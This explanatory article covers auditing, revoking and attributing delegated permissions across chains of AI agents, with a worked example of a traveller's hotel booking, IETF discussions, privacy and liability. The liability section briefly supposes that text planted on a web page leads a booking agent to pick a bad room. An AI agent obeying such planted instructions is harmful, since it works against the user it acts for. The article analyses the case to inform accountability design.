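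Thomas Fossati objected that the proposal had "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, according to a message in IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. The proposal supports part of this criticism, since the only entirely new element it lists is a data model for the records. However, each existing standard covers one piece of the problem, and an auditor needs a way to connect the pieces.

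The IETF declined the request on July 6, but the topic got a 90-minute session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The session was a "Birds of a Feather", the IETF's name for an initial discussion. Speakers presented use cases for individual users, companies' cloud systems, and audio and text records. The chairs set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and a draft charter.

The IETF stated in its agenda that the session was not a working group meeting and ruled out presentations of particular solutions, so the session was not meant for choosing a record format or protocol. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still an individual draft, which expires on March 11, 2027.

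### Withdrawing permission from a chain

An audit explains what went wrong after the fact. If Ana changes her mind before the booking goes through, she needs *revocation*, which means withdrawing a permission before it expires. A verifier can find out about a withdrawal in several ways:

| Method | How long a withdrawn credential can still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Until it expires | Agents have to renew it during long tasks |
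| List of withdrawn credentials | Until the verifier downloads an updated list | The verifier has to know whose lists to download |
| Query before each action | Until the server learns of the withdrawal | The server has to be online and sees every action |

When someone withdraws a credential in a chain, the withdrawal has to *cascade*, which means that it also cancels every credential derived from that one. If Ana withdraws the assistant's permission after the travel agent and booking agent have received credentials of their own, the withdrawal also has to cancel their credentials.

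If the booking agent's credential contains the earlier credentials in the chain, the hotel can look up each one and refuse the booking if Ana has withdrawn any of them. With ordinary token exchange, the new token may not identify the one it replaced. Sweeney points out that the token exchange standard leaves revocation to implementers, and that no existing standard can cancel a whole tree of delegations in less than a second.

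In Sharma's draft, as in Asor's, no permission can outlast the one it came from, which limits the damage if a withdrawal notice gets lost.

Cascading becomes more complicated when two agents hire the same third agent. Suppose the assistant gives the task to the travel agent and also to an agent that looks for special offers:

```
Ana -> assistant -> travel agent -> booking agent
Ana -> assistant -> offers agent -> booking agent
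```

If Ana withdraws only the travel agent's permission, the booking agent still has a valid one through the offers agent. VERA, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, likewise withdraws individual links and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent path is still valid.

This is the right result if Ana no longer trusts the travel agent but still wants to go to Lisbon. If she has called off the trip, she has to withdraw the link between herself and the assistant, because both paths depend on it. A separate permission she gave the booking company last year and forgot about would still remain in force. Her phone would need to show her everyone who can still act for her, which is difficult when agents hire other agents without telling her.

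### Ana cancels at 14:30

Suppose Ana cancels the trip at exactly 14:30:00, and her phone withdraws the assistant's permission. The booking agent hasn't heard about this. At 14:30:10 it sends the hotel a booking for 540 euros, with a credential that expires at 15:00. What happens next depends on how the hotel checks:

| Hotel's check | Result at 14:30:10 |
|---|---|
| Expiry time only | Accepts the booking |
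| List downloaded at 14:28 and updated every five minutes | Accepts the booking, but would refuse it after the update at 14:33 |
| Query to a server that cascades withdrawals | Refuses the booking if the server already knows that Ana has canceled |

None of these checks helps if the hotel also accepts bookings under the booking agent's own contract, without a credential from Ana.

Checking with the server doesn't help either if the booking request arrives a little earlier. At 14:29:59 the server would correctly report that Ana's permission was valid, and the hotel might confirm the room at 14:30:01. Withdrawing the permission doesn't undo the booking, so Ana would have to cancel under the hotel's terms and might have to pay a fee.

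Someone also needs permission to make that cancellation. If Ana's withdrawal removed all the booking agent's rights, the agent can't cancel the room it has just booked. A better withdrawal would block new bookings but let the agent check and cancel existing ones for a while. Ana's phone could also contact the hotel directly, if someone had told it which hotel.

If the hotel's confirmation gets lost, the booking agent doesn't know whether it has a room. Zhou and Zhang warn that trying again could repeat an action that had already succeeded. The agent should first ask the hotel about the original booking, using the same booking number.

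If Ana disputes the charge, the outcome may depend on those ten seconds. Suppose the booking arrived at 14:30:10 but the hotel's clock was 15 seconds slow. The hotel would have recorded it at 14:29:55, five seconds before Ana canceled. A receipt from an independent transparency log would help only if the hotel registered the booking immediately, since the receipt shows when the booking was registered, not when it arrived.

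### What the records expose

The records that would help Ana in a dispute also reveal a lot about her. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing the instructions they gave an agent, which might include a medical condition, a budget and a job interview they want to hide from an employer. Flanagan worries most that different services could use shared identifiers to link a person's activities.

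Audit records can also expose company secrets. The travel company may not want the hotel to know which other booking agents it uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even without names, a trace ID and the links between records can reveal the size and structure of a company's operations. They add that people already use similar data from software monitoring to profile accounts and prepare attacks.

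One way to address this is *selective disclosure*. The travel company puts Ana's name, her price limit and its supplier in separate fields, adds a random string to each, hashes each field and signs the list of hashes. It then shows the hotel only the price limit and that field's random string. The hotel can confirm that the limit belongs to the signed record without seeing the other fields.

The random strings are necessary because short values are easy to guess. Without them, anyone who had the hash of a whole-euro price limit below 2,000 could hash every possible number and find the match almost instantly. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want public logs to contain only hashes of conversations. An entry would still show that an interaction took place and when.

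Ana could also have a different pseudonym at each service, so that the hotel and an airline couldn't discover from their records that they had the same customer. But an auditor couldn't connect the records either, unless someone kept a list of which pseudonyms belonged together. In one version, a company replaces the names of earlier agents with a meaningless code before it sends the task to another company, and only its own audit store links the code to the names. If the travel company did this and then came under suspicion, Ana would depend on it for the evidence. Ad buyers have a similar problem with confidential seller entries.

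Companies could also encrypt the identifiers and the sensitive parts of the records so that only particular auditors can read them. The hotel would then check Ana's permission without learning the rest of the chain, and an auditor could reconstruct the chain if she complained. This is probably the best compromise for bookings like hers. PwC had a similar role in the ISBA studies, where it could see data that the companies wouldn't have shown one another. But in the first study, getting permission from each company separately took a long time. For agents, the companies would have to agree in advance on who the auditor is, what justifies opening the records, and whether Ana can request that herself.

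### Who is liable

Little about liability is settled. Flanagan calls it perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but leaves open who is responsible when an agent exceeds its user's budget or buys something the user prohibited. Kühlewind and Birkholz want their records to help a traveler get a refund, but they don't propose rules for who should pay. They also cite payment and accounting laws that require companies to be able to show who authorized a transaction. Knowing who authorized it doesn't by itself determine who bears the loss when one of several agents makes a mistake.

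The records would be most useful when one company clearly exceeded its instructions. If the travel agent raised Ana's limit from 600 to 900 euros, the records would show her which company to pursue. But if text planted on a web page led the booking agent to choose a bad room for 590 euros, the records could show that every company stayed within the limits it received. The booking company might blame the website, the website's owner might blame a hacker, and Ana might argue that the agent should have ignored the text.

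Missing records create a similar problem, because a gap in Ana's trail wouldn't prove that the company with no records was at fault. The 15% gap in the first ISBA study likewise didn't show that anyone had taken the money. The companies could agree by contract that whoever can't produce its records pays for the loss. Ana probably has no contract with the travel agent or the booking agent, so she would have to start with the company that runs her assistant.
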